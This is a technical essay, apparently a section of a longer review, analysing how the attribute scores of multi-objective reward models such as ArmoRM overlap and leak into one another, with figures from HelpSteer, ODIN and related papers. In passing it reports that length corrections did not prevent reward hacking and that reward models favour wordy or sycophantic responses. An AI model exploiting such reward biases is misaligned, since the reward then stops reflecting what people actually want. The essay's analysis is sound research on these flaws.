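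The definitions of helpfulness and correctness also overlap. One example in the HelpSteer guidelines asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response copies the passage's first sentence. The copied sentence is accurate and perfectly clear. The response is rated 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence. Helpfulness and correctness are both low because the summary is incomplete. More generally, failing to do the task lowers both ratings by definition.

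ArmoRM's 19 attributes add more overlap. *UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper behind the dataset that supplied five of them, rates instruction following on a scale from "Irrelevant" to "Comprehensive Compliance", which overlaps heavily with HelpSteer's correctness. It also describes a helpful assistant as one that gives "accurate, relevant, and up-to-date information". At least six of the 19 attributes, two for helpfulness and four for general quality, are close to overall ratings. If a response leaves out one necessary fact, half a dozen scores may fall, and the decomposition will list each as a separate reason.

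### The halo effect and a check on the ratings

People who rate something on several qualities tend to let their overall impression influence every rating. Edward Thorndike documented this halo effect in 1920, as Rao and Callison-Burch note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). It could easily have affected NVIDIA's annotators, because the same person rated a response on all five attributes. An annotator who liked a response might have rated its correctness generously without checking the facts.

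The HelpSteer2 figures allow a rough test of whether annotators' errors carry over from one attribute to another. The calculation is not NVIDIA's, and it applies two textbook formulas to NVIDIA's numbers. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with quadratically weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It was 0.791 for helpfulness and 0.793 for correctness. Suppose that these figures are the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of its variance that doesn't come from the individual annotator's error. Averaging three ratings cancels some of the error, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

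$$\rho_3 = \frac{3\rho_1}{1 + 2\rho_1} = \frac{3 \times 0.791}{1 + 2 \times 0.791} \approx 0.92.$$

The result for correctness is also 0.92, so about 8% of the variance in each label is error. Now write $t$ for the correlation that the two attributes would have if infinitely many annotators rated every response, and $e$ for the correlation between the remaining errors. Then

$$\operatorname{Corr}(a_{\text{help}}, a_{\text{corr}}) \approx 0.92\,t + 0.08\,e.$$

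If errors on helpfulness were unrelated to errors on correctness, $e$ would be 0 and the labels could not correlate above 0.92, even if annotators on average saw no difference between the attributes. The measured correlation is 0.943, which requires $e$ to be at least 0.3. So annotators who rated a response too high on helpfulness also tended to rate it too high on correctness.

The equation also limits how much of the correlation the halo effect can explain. Even if the errors were identical on both attributes, $t$ would still have to be about 0.94, so quirks of individual annotators cannot account for most of the correlation in HelpSteer2. But $t$ would include any bias that all annotators share, such as a tendency to rate both attributes higher when the tone is confident.

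For disputed responses, NVIDIA hired up to five annotators and kept the three ratings that agreed best. It removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and it dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations. Agreement among the remaining ratings partly results from this selection, so the real reliability is probably lower than 0.92 and the errors more closely related than the calculation suggests. With the agreement measured before the last filter (0.706 and 0.715), the limit for independent errors would be 0.88.

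The calculation also treats each released label as the mean of three ratings. NVIDIA may have rounded the means to whole numbers, since about 29% of the training pairs had equal helpfulness labels. Rounding would normally lower a correlation slightly, so it is unlikely to explain the excess.

ArmoRM learned from HelpSteer, the older dataset, where the problem is probably worse. A single annotator rated each response. In the first batch of HelpSteer2 ratings, before NVIDIA clarified the guidelines, annotators' agreement was only 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.472 for correctness. If HelpSteer's annotators were about that consistent, independent errors would limit the correlation between helpfulness and correctness to 0.47. Reaching 0.8525 would require errors that correlate at 0.7 or more.

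Shared errors can also have causes other than a halo effect. Some annotators are lenient about everything. An annotator who misses a false claim will rate both helpfulness and correctness too high, which is reasonable given what they believed. The check shows that the errors are related but can't separate these explanations. Errors can also lower correlations. Agreement on coherence was only 0.428, which makes the reliability of the averaged label about 0.69. If errors on coherence are independent of errors on helpfulness, the correlation between the two attributes would be about 0.62 without noise, instead of 0.50.

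### Ratings by language models

GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback ratings, and language models grade on several criteria at once in many other settings too. A halo effect in their grades is hard to measure because good work tends to be good in several ways. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 essays written for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies. The average correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across models, and it was 0.64 in the human grades that came with the essays. Sunkavalli warns that these raw correlations mostly reflect real differences in writing ability.

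To isolate the halo, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that estimates each essay's quality, each grader's severity and each competency's difficulty, then correlated the residuals, the part of the scores that these estimates didn't explain. The residual correlations averaged 0.26 for the language models. The language models showed less halo than human graders when both graded the same English essays on the same traits. On one set of essays, the residual correlation was 0.19 for the median language model and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human graders. On the other set, it was 0.37 for the median language model and 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. An earlier comparison had suggested that the language models had at least as much halo as trained people, but those people had graded different essays.

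Sunkavalli reasonably considers the comparison unresolved. The human graders' residual correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the humans were analyzed alone and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the language models were included, even though the humans' grades were the same in both analyses.

A later experiment in the same preprint is more informative because it changed only how the models were asked for grades. When six of the cheaper models graded the same essays with a separate request for each competency, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Grading the competencies together must therefore have produced roughly half of the residual correlation. UltraFeedback's template for instruction following is closer to the separate requests, because it asks GPT-4 to rate four responses on that aspect alone. That probably limits the halo in its labels, but it doesn't reduce correlation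 caused by overlapping definitions.

Comparing HelpSteer2's labels with language models' ratings also helps show how closely the labels match a plain reading of the attribute names. Rao and Callison-Burch gave written definitions of the criteria to three language models and to Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On HelpSteer2 responses, the four agreed with each other at 0.66 on average, by the same kappa measure NVIDIA used, but with the labels at only 0.31. A baseline that ignored the response matched 60.0% of the labels exactly, more than any of the four. Perplexity's Decider, a second classifier whose training data included HelpSteer2's attribute labels, matched 63.1%.

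Rao and Callison-Burch cite the 0.94 correlation between correctness and helpfulness and conclude that the labels partly reflect something other than the named criterion. They acknowledge that noisy labels, or a shared tendency to rate lower than people do, could also produce the gap in agreement. Coherence ratings are particularly noisy for language models too. On HelpSteer2, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) puts the reliability of language-model judges at 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence, compared with 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity.

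### From correlated labels to correlated scores

The shared backbone is one more reason for a reward model's scores to correlate. Whether this makes the scores correlate more than their labels depends on what the heads fail to predict. ArmoRM's five HelpSteer heads are linear regressions on the same hidden states and the same responses, so the relationship is exact on the training data. Write each label as the head's score plus a residual, $a_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$, and let $R_i^2$ be the share of the label's variance that the head predicts. The residuals of a linear regression don't correlate with its inputs, and therefore

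$$\operatorname{Corr}(a_i, a_j) = R_i R_j \operatorname{Corr}(r_i, r_j) + \sqrt{(1-R_i^2)(1-R_j^2)}\,\operatorname{Corr}(\varepsilon_i, \varepsilon_j).$$

Helpfulness and verbosity labels correlate at 0.2555 in HelpSteer. If each head predicts half of the variance in its label and the residuals are unrelated, the scores correlate at 0.51, twice as much as the labels. The correlation rises even though the relationship between the attributes is unchanged, because the scores omit the unpredictable half of each label's variance, which weakened the correlation between the labels.

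The scores can also correlate less than the labels. An annotator's good mood, for example, raises all five ratings but doesn't show in the text, so the heads can't predict it. Its effect ends up in the residuals, which then correlate strongly. The helpfulness and correctness labels correlate at 0.8525, so if the heads predicted half of the variance in each, the residuals would have to correlate at 0.7 or more. However, the heads can learn a halo that comes from a visible feature, such as a confident tone.

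There is little evidence from trained heads. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report strong correlations with verbosity, which their penalty is meant to correct, but give no figures. Verbosity and helpfulness correlate at only about 0.26 in the HelpSteer labels, so the scores probably correlate more strongly than the labels here, although part of the difference could come from the responses the team examined. *reward-lens* found that ArmoRM's internal directions for four qualities point in broadly similar ways, with cosine similarities between 0.341 and 0.954, but these similarities do not show how strongly the scores correlate.

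For comparison, *Rewards-in-Context* (2024) used two separate reward models trained on very similar data. Their scores correlated at 0.60, although both were meant to measure the same thing. Separate networks can make different mistakes about a response, whereas a mistake in a shared hidden state can affect every head that reads it. This one comparison doesn't show how large the effect is in ArmoRM. Running ArmoRM on HelpSteer's validation responses and comparing the correlations among its five scores with those among the five labels would measure it directly and take little compute.

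### When a high correlation matters

The correctness score can still be meaningful despite a correlation of 0.94. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, even though they are different things. To find out whether two measures are distinct, one has to look at cases where they should differ, such as tall six-year-olds.

Responses with different helpfulness and correctness ratings are uncommon in NVIDIA's data. HelpSteer's ratings are whole numbers, so any difference is at least one point. Given the two ratings' means, standard deviations and correlation, at most 29% of responses can have different ratings. The limit is 19% in HelpSteer2 if its ratings are also whole numbers.

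This makes agreement with the labels a weak test of what a head has learned. In HelpSteer2, general quality, again measured as the average of helpfulness and correctness, would correlate with the correctness labels at 0.99. A head that had learned only general quality could therefore match the correctness labels closely on ordinary responses. Near-duplicate scores also make the weights ambiguous, because moving weight from one score to the other hardly changes the reward.

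The small remaining difference between the two ratings may be real or may be noise. In the reliability calculation, the labels are compatible with $t = 1$, where annotators' average judgements of the two attributes are the same and every difference is an error. They are equally compatible with $t = 0.94$ and errors fully shared between the two ratings, where every difference is real. Individual annotators' ratings could be used to distinguish these cases. If two annotators working separately both rate a response as more correct than helpful more often than expected by chance, the labels contain information specific to correctness.

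The original HelpSteer paper provides some indirect evidence. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a language model to write responses with requested attribute values, then repeated the training, leaving out a different attribute each time. They measured correctness with TruthfulQA, coherence with perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better), complexity with the school grade needed to read the text, and verbosity with length.

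| Attribute left out | TruthfulQA | Perplexity | Reading grade | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.561 | 2.88 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 0.575 | 3.07 | 8.57 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 0.547 | 3.01 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 0.538 | 2.97 | 8.27 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 0.537 | 2.87 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 0.522 | 3.72 | 8.33 | 1,022 |

Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that leaving out an attribute worsens the result on its own measure. This holds for all four attributes, but only complexity and verbosity have their largest effect on their own measures. Leaving out verbosity lowered the TruthfulQA score almost three times as much as leaving out correctness did, and it worsened perplexity far more than leaving out coherence did. Leaving out helpfulness raised the TruthfulQA score while leaving out correctness lowered it, so the two were not interchangeable. The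 differences are small enough that another round of training might change the order. Still, the labels for complexity and verbosity, the two attributes most weakly correlated with helpfulness, had the clearest effects of their own.

All of this concerns the labels. To test ArmoRM's correctness head itself, one could compare its scores for a full, well-organised answer with one wrong date and a curt answer with the right date. If the full answer gets the higher correctness score, the score reflects something other than factual accuracy.

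## How one attribute's score comes to depend on another

A correctness score leaks if changing something else about a response, such as its length, changes the score even though the response's correctness stays the same. Leakage differs from correlation, which describes a collection of responses rather than the effect of changing one.

Two attributes' scores can correlate even if neither attribute affects the other's score, because better responses tend to be better in several ways. When one attribute does affect another's score, the correlation can still be zero if the effects cancel out across prompts. Suppose a correctness score rises with length on history questions and falls with length on arithmetic questions. Over a mixture of the two, its correlation with length could be zero, even though padding a response changes its score on every prompt.

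### Concept bottleneck models

Most of the research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an input and then predict an outcome from the concepts alone. For example, a model might score "increased tremors" from motion sensor readings, then use that score to diagnose Parkinson's disease. ArmoRM has much the same structure, with attribute scores as the concepts and people's preference as the outcome. Some newer reward models adopt this design deliberately.

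Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a concept score can contain information beyond its concept. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network to give the probability that an image showed a four and the probability that it showed a five. A second network used these two probabilities to predict whether the digit was odd or even. Since no image showed either digit, the concepts themselves were useless for the task. The second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

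The probability of a four depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. A nine looks more like a four than a zero does, so when the image isn't a four, the probability partly indicates which digit it is. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect geometrically. Concept scores are a projection of the input onto a few directions, and a projection preserves some of the input's structure regardless of what the directions are called. ArmoRM's scores are a projection of 4,096 numbers onto 19 directions.

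Mahinpei and colleagues finished training the first network before they trained the second, so they didn't train the concept scores to help distinguish odd from even. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also finished training ArmoRM's heads before they trained its gate. Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment suggests that this order of training doesn't prevent leakage.

This leakage is a particular problem for explaining preferences because it affects the small differences between scores. An annotator might give two responses the same correctness rating of 3, while the head gives them 0.71 and 0.74 on its scale from 0 to 1. The 0.03 difference counts towards the preference as correctness, but it could come from anything the head picks up. Rounding the scores to the annotators' five levels would remove most of these differences, but it would probably also leave many pairs tied, since ArmoRM's rewards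 for two responses typically differ by only 0.02 to 0.10.

Missing concepts make leakage worse when a model learns its concepts and its outcome together. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. Training can then push signs of spread into the tumour-grade score, and a doctor who corrects the grade will change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

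Mahinpei and colleagues produced this effect with synthetic data. Three independent concepts were each true half of the time, and the outcome was whether at least two were true. The model had slots for only two of them. The missing concept affects the outcome only when those two disagree, so someone who knew the true values of the two could reach an AUC of 0.875 (AUC is the chance that a positive case scores above a negative one, counting ties as half). The model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unnamed slot for the missing concept did not reliably help, and even with all three concepts labelled, each score predicted the other two better than chance.

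### Measuring leakage

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect a model's performance. Several measures instead compare the information in a score with the information in the true concept. They use mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which is how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$, where uncertainty is measured by the entropy $H$. Here $c_i$ is a true concept, $\hat c_i$ is the model's prediction of it, and $y$ is the outcome.

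Parisini and colleagues proposed two scores. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the amount by which $I(\hat c_i; y)$ exceeds $I(c_i; y)$, as a share of $H(y)$. It is positive if a predicted concept reveals more about the outcome than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the amount by which $I(\hat c_i; \hat c_j)$ exceeds $I(c_i; c_j)$, divided by the geometric mean of the two predictions' entropies. It is positive if two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true ones do. Both scores allow for real correlation by subtracting it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a version in which negative values count as zero. Parisini and colleagues report that the scores predict well how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts by hand.

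A low score isn't always a good sign, because concepts also leak little when the model's prediction doesn't depend on them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for four kinds of model, each trained once. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had a CTL of 0.052 and an ICL of 0.012. The lowest scores, a CTL of 0.002 and an ICL of 0.000, belonged to a model that predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts.

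Both scores would need care with a reward model, because the only available "true" concepts are noisy ratings. A head that filters out annotators' random errors will produce scores that correlate more strongly than the labels, and ICL would count this as leakage. An inaccurate head creates the opposite problem. It loses information about its own attribute, which can offset the information it gains about others and bring either score down to zero. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids the second problem with a different measure:

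$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

This is the information a score adds about the outcome for someone who already knows the true concept. It is close to the definition of leakage at the start of this section, since it holds the attribute fixed. For ArmoRM, one could take pairs of responses that careful raters judge equally correct and measure how well the difference in correctness scores predicts which response people prefer.

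### How general quality enters an attribute head

Reward models have an additional source of leakage. The output layer that Wang, Xiong and colleagues removed from ArmoRM's backbone had computed an overall reward $s = u^{\top}h$. Since the hidden state is unchanged, $s$ is still available to any linear head. The weights of every attribute head split into a part along $u$ and a part at right angles to it:

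$$w_i = \alpha_i u + w_i^{\perp}, \qquad r_i = \alpha_i s + (w_i^{\perp})^{\top} h.$$

If $\alpha_i$ is large, the score contains a large share of the old overall reward, which is a general-quality component under a specific name.

A head would use $s$ even if annotators had rated its attribute perfectly. Suppose the labels $t$ record correctness without error, and the hidden state contains two relevant quantities. One is a direct but noisy reading of correctness, $m = t + n$, where the noise $n$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The other is $s$, which correlates with correctness at $\rho$. Let $t$ and $s$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise be unrelated to both. The linear regression that best predicts the labels is then

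$$r_{\text{corr}} = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,m + \rho\,\sigma^2\,s}{1-\rho^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the correctness score is $0.26\,m + 0.59\,s$. Polishing a response enough to raise $s$ by one standard deviation, without changing its facts, raises the correctness score by 0.59 standard deviations of the labels.

This leakage makes the predictions more accurate on average, because good responses are usually more correct. It disappears only if overall quality is unrelated to correctness or the direct reading has no noise. Leakage should therefore be worst where the backbone is least able to judge the attribute itself. For example, if a response gives an obscure date that an eight-billion-parameter model doesn't know, better annotation alone wouldn't fix the leakage.

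Looking for the general-quality component doesn't require training a new model. Comparing each head's weights with the output layer that Wang, Xiong and colleagues removed would give $\alpha_i$, although the effect on the scores also depends on how much $s$ varies. *reward-lens* found similar directions for four of ArmoRM's qualities. A large shared component would produce this similarity, but overlapping labels could too.

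### Value entanglement in general language models

Preference training may not be the only reason that a hidden state mixes different kinds of goodness. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, studied this mixing in general language models, not reward models. They described 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote each description in four versions with different numbers of grammatical errors, so that grammar varied while the action stayed the same. People rated morality and grammar separately, and the two ratings correlated at only 0.05.

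Several open models mixed up grammar and morality when rating sentences. The two ratings correlated at 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and at 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water projects. Immoral content lowered the grammar ratings, but grammatical errors hardly affected the morality ratings.

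In a second set of sentences, Cho and colleagues placed an irrelevant object in the scene, such as a cheap or an expensive watch, and asked for its economic value. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action and at no more than 0.30 with the object's real price. When they reversed the direction that represents morality in the model's internal activations, the correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. This is good evidence that moral content was interfering with the economic ratings, not just correlated with them.

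The largest closed models didn't show the effect in their ratings, though some small ones did. The internal overlap was also present in models that had not yet had any instruction or preference training. Cho and colleagues suspect it comes from ordinary text, because ordinary text uses "good" for so many different things. They didn't test any reward models or any models from the Llama family, which includes ArmoRM's backbone, so we don't know how far the result applies to those models. If it does apply, choosing a backbone without preference training would not be enough to keep attributes separate.

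### Training the heads together with a preference score

ArmoRM's heads read a hidden state that preference training had already shaped. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, goes further and trains a preference score and the attribute scores at the same time. Both are linear heads on one backbone, and the loss is the sum of the two usual losses:

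$$L = -\log\sigma\big(w_S^{\top}[h(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - h(x,y_{\text{rejected}})]\big) + \big\lVert W^{\top}h(x',y') - a \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $w_S$ is the preference head, $W$ contains the attribute heads, and $a$ contains the attribute labels. The pairs in the first term and the rated responses $(x', y')$ in the second can come from different datasets. Training also updates the backbone, so the preference pairs change the hidden state that every attribute score depends on.

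This makes the attribute scores much better at picking the preferred response. For a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 preference pairs and HelpSteer2, the plain average of the attribute scores reached 79.9 on RewardBench, compared with 66.0 for a model trained on the attribute labels alone. But that average would also improve if every head became a copy of the preference head.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the average attribute score is at least $c\,r_S - \varepsilon$, where $r_S$ is the preference score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. The theorem assumes that hidden states are bounded, which makes linear scores bounded too. The inequality therefore always holds for a large enough $\varepsilon$, and it means little unless $\varepsilon$ is small. It also applies only to the average score, so it doesn't establish what any single head measures.

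A case study in the paper's appendix gives more information about the attribute names. It uses RM-Bench, a benchmark with three kinds of response pairs. In the first, the two responses share a style but differ in key information. In the second, the better response is more detailed, and in the third, it is more concise. For each attribute, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score. The table gives the normalised mean differences, with the variance in brackets for same-style pairs.

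| | Labels alone: same style | Chosen is detailed | Chosen is concise | Joint training: same style | Chosen is detailed | Chosen is concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 (0.83) | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.43 (0.62) | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Correctness | 0.00 (1.55) | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.43 (0.68) | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Coherence | 0.07 (0.74) | 0.41 | −0.28 | 0.29 (0.41) | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Complexity | 0.17 (1.29) | 0.90 | −0.56 | −0.02 (0.11) | 0.26 | −0.30 |
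| Verbosity | 0.00 (0.55) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 (0.08) | −0.30 | 0.33 |

Zhang and colleagues focus on complexity and verbosity in pairs of responses with the same style, which should score about the same on both attributes. Before joint training, the score differences were small on average but varied considerably. They varied more for complexity than for helpfulness, so a style score could decide which response won. Joint training reduced the variance from 1.29 to 0.11 for complexity and from 0.55 to 0.08 for verbosity. We can't tell from the variances alone whether this variation was leakage or noise, and responses in a similar style can still differ a little in wording.

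The other columns allow a better test. If the three kinds of pair contain the same answers in different styles, each mean difference should be an effect of the better content plus or minus an effect of the more detailed style:

$$\text{content} = \frac{d_{\text{detailed}} + d_{\text{concise}}}{2}, \qquad \text{style} = \frac{d_{\text{detailed}} - d_{\text{concise}}}{2},$$

where $d_{\text{detailed}}$ and $d_{\text{concise}}$ are the mean differences when the chosen response is the detailed or the concise one. The content effect should also equal the mean for pairs of the same style. This calculation is not in the paper, but its figures fit: the two agree to within rounding in nine of ten cases. The exception is verbosity before joint training, where the printed 0.05 for concise responses doesn't match the paper's own breakdown and is probably a misprint for −0.05.

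Before joint training, the correctness head had a content effect of 0.00 and a style effect of −0.32. It gave detailed responses lower scores whether they were right or wrong and, on average, did not distinguish better content from worse. Its score therefore showed leakage in the strict sense and also failed to measure correctness at all. After joint training, the content effect was 0.43 and the style effect was close to zero, so the score reflected correctness far better. The complexity score also improved, since it no longer responded to content.

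Coherence's content effect, by contrast, rose from 0.07 to 0.29, about two-thirds of the effect on correctness. Changing a key piece of information usually doesn't make a text harder to follow, so the coherence score now seems to contain a good deal of overall preference. Verbosity ended up with a style effect of −0.32. Its score is therefore higher for concise responses, and an explanation that credited a response with "low verbosity" would be backwards. Zhang and colleagues don't comment on the reversed sign.

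Joint training therefore had mixed effects on how well the scores matched their names. It helped the heads that had learned very little from the labels alone, but it also pulled three of the scores towards the same judgement of content. This is a single case study, and the normalisation makes it safer to compare attributes within one model than across the two.

### ArmoRM's verbosity penalty

ArmoRM's verbosity penalty removes each score's rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback, but the reward still depends on style. In Zhang and colleagues' RM-Bench results, ArmoRM picks the better response 82.5% of the time when that response is the detailed one and 50.1% when it is the concise one. This gap of 32.4 percentage points is not much smaller than that of typical single-score models, which ranged from 31.0 to 45.9 points across the seven they tested.

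Part of the problem is that $\lambda_i$, the multiple of the verbosity score that the penalty subtracts, is a constant that depends on the reference dataset. Suppose, using Pearson correlation for simplicity, that a raw score and the verbosity score have equal variance and correlate at 0.6 on the reference set. Subtracting 0.6 times the verbosity score then removes the correlation. On other prompts, where the two scores correlate at only 0.2, the same subtraction gives the corrected score a correlation of −0.38 with the verbosity score, so it favours short responses.

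The correction also pools responses to different prompts, but a reward model has to rank responses to the same prompt. A score could rise with length within every prompt and still have zero correlation with length in the pooled data, if responses to prompts that call for long answers tend to score lower.

Even a correlation of exactly zero between the corrected correctness score and verbosity would not show that verbosity has no effect on that score. The original correctness score might not leak at all, and might correlate with verbosity only because longer responses in UltraFeedback contain more correct detail. If someone then pads a response without changing its facts, the original score stays the same but the verbosity score rises, so the corrected score falls. The penalty has introduced leakage into a score that had none. This may be a good way to discourage padding, but the corrected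 score no longer measures correctness. The verbosity head may leak as well. If its score partly reflects general quality, subtracting it removes some of the credit that a response earned for being good.

### ODIN and later corrections for length

*ODIN* (2024), which came out a few months before ArmoRM, builds the separation into training. Its reward model has a quality head and a length head on the same hidden state. Their sum has to predict people's choices, and an additional loss controls how the two share the work:

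$$L_{\text{length}} = \big|\operatorname{Corr}(r_Q, \text{length})\big| - \operatorname{Corr}(r_L, \text{length}).$$

One of ODIN's losses pushes the quality score $r_Q$ towards zero correlation with length and the length score $r_L$ towards perfect correlation. Without this loss, the split of the reward between the two heads would be arbitrary, since many pairs of heads have the same sum. Another loss makes the heads' weights, $w_Q$ and $w_L$, orthogonal. This doesn't by itself make the scores uncorrelated. Their covariance is $w_Q^{\top}\Sigma\,w_L$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden state, and it can be far from zero even if $w_Q^{\top}w_L = 0$. When developers train a language model with ODIN, they discard the length head and use only the quality score.

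On a test set of human choices, Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.422 for an ordinary reward model to 0.008 for ODIN's quality score, while accuracy dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The results for different kinds of pairs are less impressive.

| | Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | Accuracy when the rejected response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 86.8% | 39.3% |
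| ODIN's quality score | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People chose the longer response in 66% of pairs. It follows that the ordinary model preferred the longer response about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%, so ODIN still picked the longer response more often than people did. The correlation was almost zero because it pooled responses to different prompts, a weakness that ArmoRM's penalty shares. Longer responses are often better, so preferring them doesn't prove leakage. But when people had chosen the shorter response, ODIN still picked the longer one more than half of the time.

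Later work has not solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that ODIN didn't prevent reward hacking when the prompts came from a different source than the training data. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five single-score reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer and with a wordy version of the same correct answer, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. An older model favoured wordy answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to avoid length bias, picked the correct answer less often when it was wordy.

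Fein and colleagues do not aim for a reward with no correlation to length. They want length to make no difference when correctness is fixed, which is the absence of leakage. To get closer to this, they averaged the hidden states of the wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed this direction from every hidden state. For a linear head with weights $w$, the corrected score is

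$$w^{\top}\big(h - (p^{\top}h)\,p\big) = w^{\top}h - (w^{\top}p)\,(p^{\top}h).$$

This has the same form as ArmoRM's penalty, a score minus a multiple of a verbosity measure, but $p$ comes from answers that vary in wordiness and not in correctness, and the multiple comes from the head's own weights instead of a pooled correlation. When the models chose among 64 responses to one prompt, the average absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general requests and from 0.076 to 0.007 on mathematics problems. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. For the general requests, Fein and colleagues had to compute $p$ from new examples, because the best direction depends on the kind of prompt.

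The same method failed for sycophancy, the tendency to favour responses that agree with the user. Reducing agreement with users who were wrong had side effects such as reducing agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues conclude that the hidden state represents agreement along the same direction as useful information. Removing general quality from a correctness score would probably be difficult for the same reason, since correctness is a large part of general quality.

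## What the weights on the attributes do and do not say

Even attribute scores free of leakage would not show how much each attribute counted towards a preference, because that also depends on the weights. Write $\Delta r_i$ for the first response's raw score on attribute $i$ minus the second response's. For two responses to the same prompt, ArmoRM's rewards differ by

$$\Delta R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(\Delta r_i - \lambda_i\,\Delta r_{\text{verb}}\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} c_i(x)\,\Delta r_i.$$

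The right-hand side is the sum of the contributions. The middle expression is the same sum written with the gating weights $g_i(x)$ and the corrected scores.

The weights cannot explain on their own why the model prefers one response to the other, because the gate computes them from the prompt alone. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of every $\Delta r_i$ and reverses the preference, but leaves the weights unchanged.

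### The coefficients for a list of synonyms

The demonstration that Wang, Xiong and colleagues published with ArmoRM prints such a list for a request for synonyms of "beautiful", labeled a random sample in a code comment. The coefficients are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. The demonstration scores only one response, so there is no preference to explain. It would also print the same three coefficients for any other response to this request, even a list of antonyms.

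The minus sign on verbosity comes from the verbosity penalty, since the gating weights themselves cannot be negative. Take a model with only two attributes, correctness and verbosity, with gating weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose the penalty subtracts 0.3 times the verbosity score from the correctness score. For verbosity itself, the multiple can only be 1, because subtracting any other multiple of a score from itself leaves a perfect correlation. The effective coefficient of verbosity is then

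$$c_{\text{verb}} = 0.1 - (0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 1) = -0.27.$$

The gating weight on verbosity cancels out, and only the penalties on the other scores remain. The coefficient of −0.109 therefore comes from the gate's weights on the other attributes, not from any weight it gave to brevity for lists of synonyms. The multiples $\lambda_i$, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues had fixed on UltraFeedback before they trained the gate, turned those weights into a penalty on verbosity.

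The two ways of writing $\Delta R$ can lead to different explanations. In the two-attribute model, suppose the first response leads by 0.10 on raw correctness and by 0.20 on verbosity. With effective coefficients, correctness contributes +0.090 and verbosity −0.054, so the response won on correctness despite being wordier. With gating weights, the corrected correctness score leads by only 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.04 and contributes 0.036, while verbosity contributes nothing. The total is 0.036 in both cases. The demonstration code and the contributions here use effective coefficients, but someone who reads the gating weights directly from the model will get the second explanation.

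### From a coefficient to a contribution

A large coefficient produces a large contribution only if the two responses differ on that score. If ArmoRM's code-complexity head gave two lists of synonyms scores of 0.41 and 0.42, the contribution would be 0.199 × 0.01, or about 0.002. A difference of 0.10 in instruction following would contribute 0.008, four times as much, even though its coefficient is less than half as large.

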